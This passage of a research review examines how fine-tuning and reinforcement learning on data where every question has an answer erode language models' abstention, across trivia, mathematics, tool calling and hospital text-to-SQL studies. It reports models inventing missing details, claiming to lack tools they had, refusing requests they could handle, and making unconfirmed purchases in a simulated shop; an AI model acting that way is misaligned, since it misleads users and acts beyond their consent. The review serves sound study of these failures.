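Here *R* is the activation at some layer, *θ* and *θ*′ are the parameters before and after the step, *η* is the learning rate and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. *M* is a mask that sets the gradient to zero for any parameters the developer has frozen.

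A model's activations change smoothly with its parameters, so within a bounded region there is a maximum rate, *C*, at which the activations can change. The step moves the parameters by a distance of *η*‖*M*∇*L*‖, and multiplying this by *C* gives the first limit. The second follows because setting some entries of a vector to zero can't make it longer. Freezing parameters therefore lowers the limit on drift or leaves it unchanged, and their remedy relies partly on this.

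The formula doesn't include abstention, and Shen and colleagues describe the link between drift and abstention as empirical, not guaranteed. The formula also gives only an upper limit on how far the activations move, not the actual distance or direction. The comparison holds only if the learning rate is the same with and without freezing, but in their experiments it was two to three times higher with freezing. If a random fifth of the parameters remain trainable, the gradient's length falls to about √0.2, or 45%, of its full value. Doubling the learning rate then brings the limit back to 89% of the one for full fine-tuning, and tripling it brings the limit to 134%.

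Their measurements are more persuasive than the formula. As they froze more of the parameters, activations for unseen questions shifted less, and hardly at all along the direction associated with abstention, while activations for the training questions still shifted. Freezing more parameters also generally preserved more abstention, which was highest with 80% frozen.

Still, any change in behaviour involves some drift, because a model whose final activations stayed the same would give the same responses. Drift therefore describes how abstention disappears inside the model, but it doesn't identify which feature of the training data causes the loss.

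### Three changes at once

Both studies show that fine-tuning an instruct model on ordinary question-and-answer data can remove abstention, but they don't show that the lack of unanswerable questions is the reason, because the fine-tuning data differed from the original model's training data in at least three ways.

The most obvious difference is the format. The original Llama model answered unknown questions with two or three polite sentences, while the fine-tuned one replied "5." or "16." A reply that contains only a number or a name has no obvious place for "I couldn't find any information on that person". The fine-tuned model could still write "Unknown", but no training example shows it doing so. Part of what looks like lost abstention may be a learned habit of giving short replies.

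Format probably doesn't fully explain the loss of abstention. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments, which updated only some of the parameters, the model kept writing full sentences, which left it room to admit that it didn't know, but it still told the user that "the general warranty period was 2 years".

Shen and colleagues' three datasets also taught new facts. Every item was new to the models, while HotpotQA and MedMCQA probably mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. Becker and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of this factor. They kept the same 302 refusals in the training data and varied the share of claims the model already knew. Besides the biographies, they asked each model about 500 real-world entities in fields such as computing, finance and geography. The model refused 97 requests when it had known all the factual claims in its training answers, 45 when it had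 known half of them, and 22 when it had known none. New facts suppressed abstention, as they had with the biographies. But these models started from a base model, so the experiment shows how much abstention they learned rather than how much they lost.

The third difference, the lack of items that call for abstention, is the subject of this report. When Shen and colleagues mixed such items into the training data, judged abstention stayed at roughly 0.8 with PISTOL but fell below 0.5 with TOFU. This suggests that the lack of such items accounts for much of the loss, at least with PISTOL. But if the added targets were full-sentence refusals, they also changed the format by showing the model that some replies should be long.

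Shen and colleagues also tried *R-Tuning*, which adds statements of uncertainty to the training data, and abstention still fell below 5% with PISTOL and RWD and below 20% with TOFU. But in their version, the model gives its answer first and then adds that it is unsure. The judges had instructions to count guesses as failures to abstain, so a model that did exactly what *R-Tuning* taught it could have scored 0 for abstention.

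Researchers could separate the three factors by fine-tuning four copies of one instruct model on datasets of equal size for the same number of steps.

| Copy | Format of the answers | Facts | Unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model's usual full sentences | Already known to the model | None |
| B | A few words | Already known to the model | None |
| C | A few words | New to the model | None |
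| D | A few words | New to the model | Some, with "Unknown" as the target |

Comparing the original model with copy A would show the effect of further training on answers without a new format or new facts. Any further drop in abstention from A to B would be due to the format, and any from B to C would be due to the new facts. If D abstained more than C, and on the right questions, the difference would show how much the unanswerable items help, because their targets are as short as all the others. The judges would have to count a bare "Unknown" as an abstention, or the test would penalise the short format.

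If most of the loss of abstention appeared between A and B, a developer could avoid it by writing the training answers in the model's usual style, without adding any unanswerable questions. If it appeared between B and C, removing unfamiliar facts would help more than changing the style. The slope argument predicts little loss in A, even though every question in A's dataset is answered, just as in C's.

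## Reinforcement learning on problems that all have solutions

Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids two of the complications in the before-and-after tests. Because the model writes its own responses, training doesn't impose a terse style or supply facts the model lacks. That leaves a set of problems that all have solutions and a reward for solving them. Developers mostly use this kind of training for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

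### Refusals before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on 40,007 solvable competition problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scored 0, so a guess could never score lower than an abstention. Refusing an unanswerable problem would also have scored 1, but this training set contained no such problems.

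The researchers tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 school-level problems from UMWP, 1,032 questions from SelfAware, and 246 altered competition problems from their own collection, SUM. In one SUM problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original, the integers began with 1, but the altered version omits this condition. A model trained on solvable problems assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. But the integers from 18 to 52 with 21 erased also give that average.

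| Model | UMWP refused after training | SUM refused after training | SelfAware refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Even before training, the models refused few of these questions, with average refusal rates across the three sets between 0% and 20%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, the rate fell from 30% to 8%. The headline result, that training can cut refusal rates by more than 80%, is a relative reduction, so a drop of 9 percentage points, from 10% to 1%, counts as a 90% cut.

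The models stopped refusing even though every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The test counted only that exact phrase as a refusal, so "cannot be determined" would have counted as an answer. Refusal rates before training also depend heavily on the prompt. *Abstain-R1* used a different prompt and recorded a 71% refusal rate on SelfAware for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

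The main results give accuracy on answerable problems but not refusals, so they don't show how well the original models chose when to refuse. Some small models are bad at choosing when to refuse. In *Abstain-R1*'s tests, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 9% of unanswerable questions and 19% of answerable ones. Users would lose very little if a model stopped abstaining in that way.

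The study includes a comparison that most supervised studies lack. The researchers repeated the training with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable, and three of the four models then refused at least 70% of the questions in every set. General degradation from further training therefore can't explain the low refusal rates in the table. But the new training also rewarded models for refusing the unanswerable problems, so the data and the incentive changed together.

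### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the same loss across a much wider range of questions. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, while others have a false premise, lack context, depend on opinion, are unclear or concern events after the model's training. The researchers tested 20 models from mid-2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Size made almost no difference to abstention recall among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

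Their clearest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Recall rose on most kinds of question after SFT and again after training on pairs of better and worse responses. It then fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions whose results a program could check.

Questions with missing context were an exception, because recall on them had already dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained few such questions. If so, SFT taught the model to abstain on the kinds of question it covered well but made it less likely to abstain on a kind it rarely included. That would fit the argument about data in which every question gets an answer, although the researchers didn't test this explanation by adding more questions with missing context.

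The paper's best-known result, that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%, comes from comparing two pairs of models: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models had lower recall even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. But both learned by imitating written chains of reasoning (SFT), so the 24% figure shows the effect of training a model to reason at length, not of reinforcement learning itself.

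*Abstain-R1* compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. The two share a base model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Test set | V3 abstention recall | V3 false abstention | R1 abstention recall | R1 false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 58.4% | 10.9% | 52.2% | 8.5% |
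| Abstain-QA | 31.2% | 4.3% | 9.1% | 0.2% |

On Abstain-QA, which uses multiple-choice questions, R1 almost stopped abstaining. The drop on Abstain-Test was much smaller. The two models also differ in their other training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the change.

Longer reasoning can reduce abstention even when the model's parameters stay the same. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it give a final answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention recall got worse on UMWP and didn't improve on a version of GSM8K with the context removed. The model often used the extra reasoning to invent the missing information. Results for o1 were mixed.

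A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no large loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, and a later study, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), supports them. Adding a line to the prompt made open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters abstain more often, but the models still didn't follow the confidence threshold in the question. The measured abstention rate also depended heavily on how abstentions were counted. For one model, a grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule requiring an explicit declaration counted 1%.

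More recent models still miss many of these questions. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026) and the site's pages on QAQA, FreshQA and BIG-Bench Known Unknowns list May 2026 scores for three models that newer ones have since replaced. The percentages are consistent with samples of 100 questions (46 for Known Unknowns), so false abstention can be calculated. Each cell below gives abstention recall, then false abstention.

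| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with missing or contradictory information (UMWP) | 68%, 0% | 62%, 0% | 62%, 0% |
| Questionable assumption (QAQA) | 59%, 24% | 56%, 13% | 67%, 11% |
| Answer may be out of date (FreshQA) | 36%, 14% | 73%, 27% | 20%, 0% |
| Nobody knows the answer (Known Unknowns) | 96%, 9% | 100%, 13% | 83%, 13% |

All three models abstained on most questions that nobody can answer, as the 2025 models did, but they failed to abstain on about a third of the faulty mathematics problems. The samples are too small to rank the models, since the gap between 62% and 68% is three questions. Wizwand also lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in *TIAR* (2026) to abstain, using reinforcement learning. That model's recall was within 15 points of the best of the three larger models on every set, so targeted training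 may matter more than size.

### Finding the flaw and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer. A model would write that something was missing and then give a definite answer. But counting these expressions as abstentions reduced precision, because models such as s1.1 constantly express doubt, even on problems they can solve.

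In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this behaviour in five open reasoning models. They instructed the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On SUM's unanswerable problems, many of the responses that failed to abstain also gave no answer.

| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Reached no conclusion |
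|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

In the most common failure, the model kept trying new approaches until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after noting that the problem couldn't be solved. Abstention recall counts this the same as a made-up answer, although it is much less likely to mislead a user. A test that forces a final answer, as Kirichenko and colleagues' did, may turn some of these unfinished attempts into made-up answers.

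Liu, Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the flaw by interrupting their reasoning at many points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had reached no conclusion, it answered "I don't know" at least once. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

Both tests can overstate how well the models recognize unanswerable problems. A model that is interrupted many times has many chances to say "I don't know", and asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is. Linear probes give better evidence because they reveal nothing to the model. The probes were trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. This fits the distinction between knowing and saying that Shi, Wang and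 colleagues drew for supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the gap, because the researchers didn't test the models as they were before reasoning training.

### Paying for abstention on unanswerable problems

If the reward favours guessing, an obvious remedy is to reward abstaining. *Abstain-R1* does this with labelled unanswerable problems. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, about half of them unanswerable, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable mathematics problems.

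| Response | Reward if answerable | Reward if unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A correctly formatted response of any kind earned 1 more. A separate language model checked each explanation against a reference.

This scheme penalizes abstaining on a solvable problem more than answering it wrongly, so it trains the model to detect faulty problems, not to admit that a sound one is too hard. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is answerable. Even with a perfect explanation, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the model is more than 60% sure that the problem is unanswerable. Without the −1 penalty, that threshold would be 33%.

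The results on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions from several fields, show how the data and the penalty affect the model.

| Version | Correct, answerable questions | False abstention | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% |
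| Both stages, no penalty for false abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Both stages, full reward | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The researchers conclude that the model's gains didn't make it worse at answerable questions, because its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the same model reached 67.5% when trained without unanswerable problems. Compared with that version, the full model answered about 20 percentage points fewer of the answerable questions and got 10 points fewer right. Roughly half of its extra abstentions therefore replaced correct answers.

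The version trained only with reinforcement learning had a slightly larger refusal difference than the full model, at 53 points compared with 48. This model already abstained now and then, so reinforcement learning could reward it for abstaining, which Goldberg had warned isn't possible when a model never abstains. The worked examples mainly taught the full model to explain why it was abstaining. The version without them abstained with the right explanation on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full model.

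Improvements outside the training material were uneven. On Abstain-QA, recall rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On the subset drawn from MMLU's exam questions, recall hardly changed.

### Paying for abstention on solvable problems

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used no unanswerable problems and no labels showing which problems were too hard. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" a value *c* between 0 and 1. In principle, the model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*.

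In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find that policy. With *c* at 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to abstain on every training problem. Abstaining is easy and earns reward immediately, while solving problems takes longer to learn. Once the model almost always abstains, it produces hardly any correct answers to reinforce. Arora and colleagues proved that the gradient, which determines the size of each update, shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, because the gradient is at most proportional to the combined probability of the other outcomes.

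Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

*J* = (1 − *c*) ln *p*_S + *c* ln(1 − *p*_E),

where *p*_S is the probability of a correct answer and *p*_E that of a wrong one. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and a model that almost always abstains raises its success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% by abstaining less. Its average reward increases by only 0.0006, but *J* increases by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. The logarithm keeps rare successes valuable.

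The change also alters the best policy. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p* when it tries. To maximise *J*, it should always try when *p* is at least *c*, and otherwise try a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.1, that is 22% of the time, whereas maximising the average reward would mean never trying.

The researchers trained each model with five values of *c* at once, each paired with an instruction ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". Compared with the most optimistic instruction, the most cautious one reduced the 4B model's error rate on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 points. Only about 4% of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers. Abstaining loses few correct answers on a test where most answers are wrong, but abstaining equally often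 at random would have lowered the success rate by far more than 3 points.

The reasoning also changed. A model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards wrote "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1", while the GracefulRL model wrote that it wasn't confident and then abstained.

To test whether this caution carried over to unanswerable questions, Arora and colleagues ran the 4B model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. Average F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. But refusing every question would give an F1 of about 0.62 on the pooled set, because 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. The researchers also detected abstentions differently for the two models, using exact matching for their own and a language-model judge for Qwen's. Caution learned on solvable mathematics seems to transfer to some extent, but the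 F1 scores alone don't show how selective it is.

The method can also be used for tasks other than answering questions. In Minesweeper, where the model could avoid losing by making no risky moves, setting *c* to 0.5 cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. But the method isn't completely stable. In a maze task with *c* at 0.8, the model still learned to take the safe exit every time when each update used 16 or 32 attempts, though not when it used 64.

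### Whether the data or the reward is at fault

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) isolated the effect of the reward. Every run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same solvable GSM8K problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", with a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of test problems, and about 70% of its answers to the training problems were correct. At that accuracy, a penalty of 2.34 would give answering every problem the same average reward as always abstaining.

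| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstention after training |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.87 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 6% |
| 9.36 | 99% or more in two runs |

The data were identical, so the reward alone moved abstention from almost never to almost always. But the reward didn't teach the model when to abstain. Even with a penalty of 9.36, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than about 90% sure, yet it abstained on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Arora and colleagues found the same kind of collapse with ordinary reinforcement learning.

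Together, these studies suggest that the reward directly causes models to stop abstaining in reinforcement fine-tuning. A model can still learn to abstain when every problem in the dataset has a solution, provided that "I don't know" earns a higher reward than a wrong answer and training doesn't collapse. In supervised fine-tuning, the data and the reward can't be separated, because the loss rewards the model for matching the targets in the data.

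The choice of training problems matters when the reward depends on their labels. Shi, Zhao and Song's rule rewarded refusal only on problems labelled unanswerable, so a training set without any never rewarded it. *Abstain-R1*'s rule penalized abstention on every solvable problem. Training without unanswerable problems therefore discouraged abstention even more strongly, and the model's recall fell to 4.4%. In both cases, adding unanswerable problems allowed the model to be rewarded for abstaining.

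None of these experiments added unanswerable problems without rewarding abstention on them. If abstention stayed low in such a test, that would confirm that unanswerable problems increase abstention only because abstaining on them is rewarded. Researchers could also compare unanswerable problems with solvable ones that are far too hard for the model, giving the same reward for abstaining on each. This would show whether a model needs to see faulty problems to recognise them, or whether learning to judge its own chances of solving a problem is enough.

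## Cases from tool calling, database queries and medicine

A model that operates software should make no call if none of its tools can do what the user wants, and a model that writes database queries should write none if the database doesn't hold the answer. Developers train these models mostly on successful calls and queries, so these tasks show how training on data that always includes an answer affects a model in something close to practical use. The evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence from trivia questions, because one dataset can change the model's output format, its subject matter and how readily it declines to answer, all at once.

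### Tool calling and the irrelevance test

In tool calling, a model receives a user's request and a list of functions it may use, each with a name, a description and parameters. If the user asks for today's weather in Palo Alto, the model might write get_weather("Palo Alto", "today"). Other software runs the call and returns the result to the model.

The standard test is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Most of its questions come with at least one suitable function, but its irrelevance questions come with none. For example, a user might ask "What is 1 + 2?" when the only available function multiplies numbers. The model should make no call on these questions. Irrelevance detection is the share of them on which the model makes no call, so it is a kind of abstention recall.

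Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) describe in *APIGen* how they built the xLAM dataset of about 60,000 function-calling examples. Language models wrote requests and matching calls for 3,673 real functions. A program checked the format of each call and ran it, and another language model judged whether the result met the request. The researchers dropped every item that failed a check, including calls that ran but gave meaningless results because the request was infeasible. All four types of item in the dataset have one or more calls as the target. Some of the infeasible requests could have become training items with "no call" as the target, so a sensible quality check helped make the dataset answer-always.

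### Removing the correct function

In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on the xLAM data. As the models got better at making function calls, they got worse at detecting irrelevant functions. To counter this, the researchers sampled 7,500 items from the same dataset, removed the correct function from each item's list of functions and replaced the target answer with an empty list. These items made up 11% of the enlarged dataset.

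They chose this number after training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on sets of 10,000 examples with different shares of such items. A larger share improved irrelevance detection but made the model worse at calling functions, and overall results were best at around 10%. Because the total was fixed, each added item replaced a successful call, so some of the loss in calling may come from having fewer calls to learn from.

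The main results don't compare the same model with and without the 7,500 items, so it is hard to say how much those items helped. The closest comparison is with the xLAM models, which Liu, Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned on the original data.

| Model | 7,500 items added | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-1.3B | No | 61.2% |
| Hammer-1.5B | Yes | 72.2% |
| xLAM-7B | No | 79.8% |
| Hammer-7B | Yes | 72.9% |

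The items appear to have helped in the smaller pair and hurt in the larger one. But the xLAM models started from DeepSeek-Coder and the Hammer models from Qwen. When training Hammer, Lin and colleagues also replaced function names with random strings so that the models would rely on the descriptions.

xLAM-7B is a problem for the idea that data full of calls always makes a model call too much. On an earlier version of the leaderboard it detected 80.4% of irrelevant functions, while the DeepSeek model it started from detected 57.1%. The starting model was poor at the whole task, with an overall score of 40%, and a model that can't match requests to functions can't tell when nothing matches. Learning the task may have improved its restraint more than the lack of "no call" targets harmed it. The xLAM training pipeline can also combine several datasets, so examples from elsewhere may have helped.

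### What a model does instead of calling

Another weakness of irrelevance detection is that it doesn't measure what the model does when it makes no call. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests which of four responses a model chooses: making a call, asking for a missing detail, saying that the question can't be answered with the available tools, or answering directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. In one example, a user asks for a student's grades, but the only function retrieves student records.

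The researchers also reviewed public training datasets and found only one, Glaive v2, that included requests with a missing function or missing information. Two other popular datasets, Hermes and APIGen's, had no such requests.

Only the Llama models called a function every time, as might be expected of models trained on such data. The Qwen and xLAM models often made no call when none was appropriate, but they then tended to answer directly or ask for more information, and hardly ever said that they couldn't answer. The BFCL irrelevance test checks only whether a model refrains from making a call, so a model that then invents the student's grades still passes. xLAM-7B had the highest score on this test of the eight open models tested, at 79.8%, but its F1 on When2Call, averaged over the types of response, was only 31.5 out of 100.

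Even when the prompt listed no functions, Llama 3.1 8B chose to call one 67% of the time, GPT-4o 26% and Qwen 2.5 7B 21%.

Ross and colleagues then trained two base models in three ways. The baseline used public tool-calling data. The second version added 4,000 examples in which the model should ask a follow-up question or admit that it can't do the task, along with 2,000 more tool calls. The third took the baseline and trained it further on pairs of better and worse responses (preference training).

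| Model and training | When2Call F1 | Correct calls on BFCL | Irrelevance detection on BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, public data | 29.7 | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, items added | 48.1 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training | 51.0 | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, public data | 31.9 | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, items added | 49.4 | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference training | 52.4 | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding the items raised irrelevance detection by about 25 points in both models but lowered correct calls by 5 or 6 points. With preference training, the 8B model kept all its correct calls and gained 42 points of irrelevance detection. A preference pair shows the model both what to do and what to avoid, and the researchers included extra pairs in which a correct call was preferred to a faulty one.

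Part of the gain on When2Call may come from learning the test's wording, since the same method produced the training and test questions. The BFCL results don't have this problem. They support the claim that ordinary tool-calling data doesn't teach restraint well, even when it includes some unanswerable items from Glaive. They don't show whether such data removes restraint, because both models were trained from base models.

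The quality of the added items also mattered. When the researchers randomly paired functions with unrelated questions, the 4B model did better on When2Call but became reluctant to call functions it should have used.

### Functions that almost fit

Random mismatches are also a poor test. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave five models randomly chosen functions, and no model made a call more than 0.16% of the time. They then built 5,050 near misses, in which every detail of the request fits a parameter but the function does something else. In one, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available function checks for sales on Nintendo Switch games and takes a title and a region.

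The models wrongly called the function in 10.5% to 41.9% of these near misses. With more matching parameters, the highest rate reached 90.4%. Replacing one parameter with one the user hadn't mentioned reduced wrong calls by 58% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in Watt-Tool-8B, although the function was equally useless in both cases.

The models appear to take the closest match without checking it, a shortcut that training data without unanswerable questions should encourage. But all five models were trained before the study, so it can't show where the shortcut came from.

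### When fine-tuning overwrites restraint

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested the effect of the data directly. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already showed some restraint that fine-tuning could reduce. They fine-tuned it on about 21,000 examples, around 6,000 from a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and 15,000 from public tool-calling datasets.

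Their first attempt unexpectedly made the model fail to call tools it had. Many of the public examples contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training, the model made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests, although it had the right function each time. In 255 of those cases, it claimed not to have the tool it had just received. Tests on office tasks did not reveal the problem, because the model completed more than 99% of them.

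The researchers then removed 1,751 public examples with stock refusals and limited the number that opened without a call. Every remaining public example contained a call. The office data still included some requests that needed no tool, so the dataset wasn't strictly answer-always, but it contained no examples where a function looked suitable and wasn't.

They also tried adding two kinds of training examples in which the assistant declines. For the missing-tool examples, they removed the necessary tool from 299 office tasks and made the target a short statement of what the assistant couldn't do. For the near-miss examples, they took public requests and replaced the original functions with one to three others on similar topics. They gave 6,000 of these to the original model, which declined 3,831, and used 1,500 of its replies as targets.

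The table shows how often each version made no call on BFCL's 240 irrelevance questions and on 800 questions that had a suitable function. The percentages in the last column come from adding up the paper's counts for three types of question.

| Training data | No call, irrelevant functions | No call, suitable function |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 0.3% |
| Stock refusals included | 95.8% | 82.9% |
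| Stock refusals removed | 75.0% | 0.3% |
| Stock refusals removed, missing-tool examples added | 75.0% | 0% |
| Stock refusals removed, near-miss examples added | 89.6% | 0.1% |

The version with stock refusals has the highest abstention recall but is nearly useless. Removing the refusals fixed that, though the model then made a tool call on 33 more of the 240 irrelevance questions than it had before any fine-tuning.

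In the sampled errors, the model picked the function closest to the topic and made up any details it lacked. It called a function for the internal rate of return when asked for an external rate of return, and used a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. When asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant.

The near-miss examples prevented this loss without making the model refuse requests it could handle. The refusal difference was +88.5 for the original model, +74.8 with stock refusals removed and +89.5 with near misses added. Further training alone can't explain the drop, because the near-miss version got the same amount of training on mostly the same data. This is some of the best evidence that a lack of suitable unanswerable items can remove abstention a model already had, although it comes from one small model with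 one training run per version.

The missing-tool examples didn't help on this test, and they made things worse on a larger set of irrelevance questions written by users, where the model declined 586 of 884 instead of 656. They did help on the office tasks, where the model became much less likely to act on emails from people who had never written, and its success rate on those tasks rose from 19% to 58%. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model learns to decline in response to the particular cue in its examples, which here was a missing tool rather than a tool that almost fits.

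That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. There were 1,500 near-miss examples and only about 600 missing-tool ones, counting each office task in both of its formats. The near misses covered a wide range of public functions, and their targets were in the original model's own words, which may have helped preserve its earlier behaviour. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, removing the correct function did improve irrelevance detection, perhaps because their examples drew on thousands of functions, while the office had only 18.

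The near-miss examples also made the model act more often without the user's confirmation. In a simulated online shop that none of the training data covered, the original model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The version with stock refusals removed made 24, and adding near misses raised this to 64. The model had apparently learned to choose more sharply between calling a tool and declining, but stopped to ask less often. A developer who wants a model to ask for confirmation probably has to include examples of that as well.

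### Differences between starting models

The same filtered data had very different effects on other small instruct models.

| Starting model | Irrelevance detection before | Irrelevance detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8% | 75.0% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2% | 35.4% |
| Falcon3-3B | 34.6% | 34.2% |

The slope argument predicts a small loss for Falcon3-3B, which had little restraint to begin with. But it doesn't explain why Qwen3-1.7B lost 46 points and Qwen3-4B only 14, since they started from similar levels. Fine-tuning may overwrite existing behavior more easily in smaller models.

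Phi-4-mini's starting score of 87.5% in the table comes from a more lenient scoring program than the official one, because it recognises calls in the wrong format. The official program couldn't read any of the model's calls, so it counted every response as a correct decline and gave the model 100%. With the official score, the loss would have looked twice as large.

Small models could also learn to decline too often. With missing-tool examples in its training data, Falcon3-3B went from 6.20 tool calls per shopping task to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35% to 17%.

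In another experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model against refusals. They started from the version of Qwen3-4B with stock refusals removed, added 996 pairs, each with a correct call and a stock refusal, and trained the model to make the refusal less likely. After 300 steps, irrelevance detection was 36.2%, compared with 77.5% in a copy that had 300 more steps of ordinary training without the pairs. Although every refusal in the pairs was unjustified, the model also made fewer justified ones.

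### Unanswerable questions in hospital databases

A text-to-SQL model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a Korean university hospital what they would like to know from patient records. The 222 participants supplied 1,742 questions, which the researchers turned into templates and linked to two public databases of intensive-care records. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from these databases. The databases hold no future appointments, for example, so no query can find a patient's next visit. Other questions, such as what effect a drug has, need outside knowledge.

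Unanswerable questions made up a third of the validation and test sets, but the researchers left them out of the training set. They were following work on dialogue systems, where researchers often exclude out-of-scope requests from training because developers can't collect examples of everything users might ask. Testing a system on the kinds of unanswerable questions it saw in training might also overstate how well it handles others. This is a reasonable test design, but anyone who fine-tunes a model on the training set alone is using data in which every question has an answer.

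The baseline was T5, an older language model. The table shows its results on one of the databases, with and without a rule that rejects queries when the model's uncertainty is high. The rule measures uncertainty as the highest entropy at any token while the model writes the query.

| Rule | Correct, share of queries run | Correct, share of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Run every query | 64.0% | 95.4% |
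| Split queries into two clusters by uncertainty | 75.0% | 94.8% |
| Use a cut-off that rejects a third of validation queries | 88.8% | 91.1% |

With no rule for when to abstain, the model wrote a query for every question, including the third that were unanswerable. More than a third of its queries were wrong, even though it was very good at the questions it had been trained to answer. The cut-off prevented most of these errors and lowered correct answers by 4 points, so the model's uncertainty contained useful information that was missing from its outputs.

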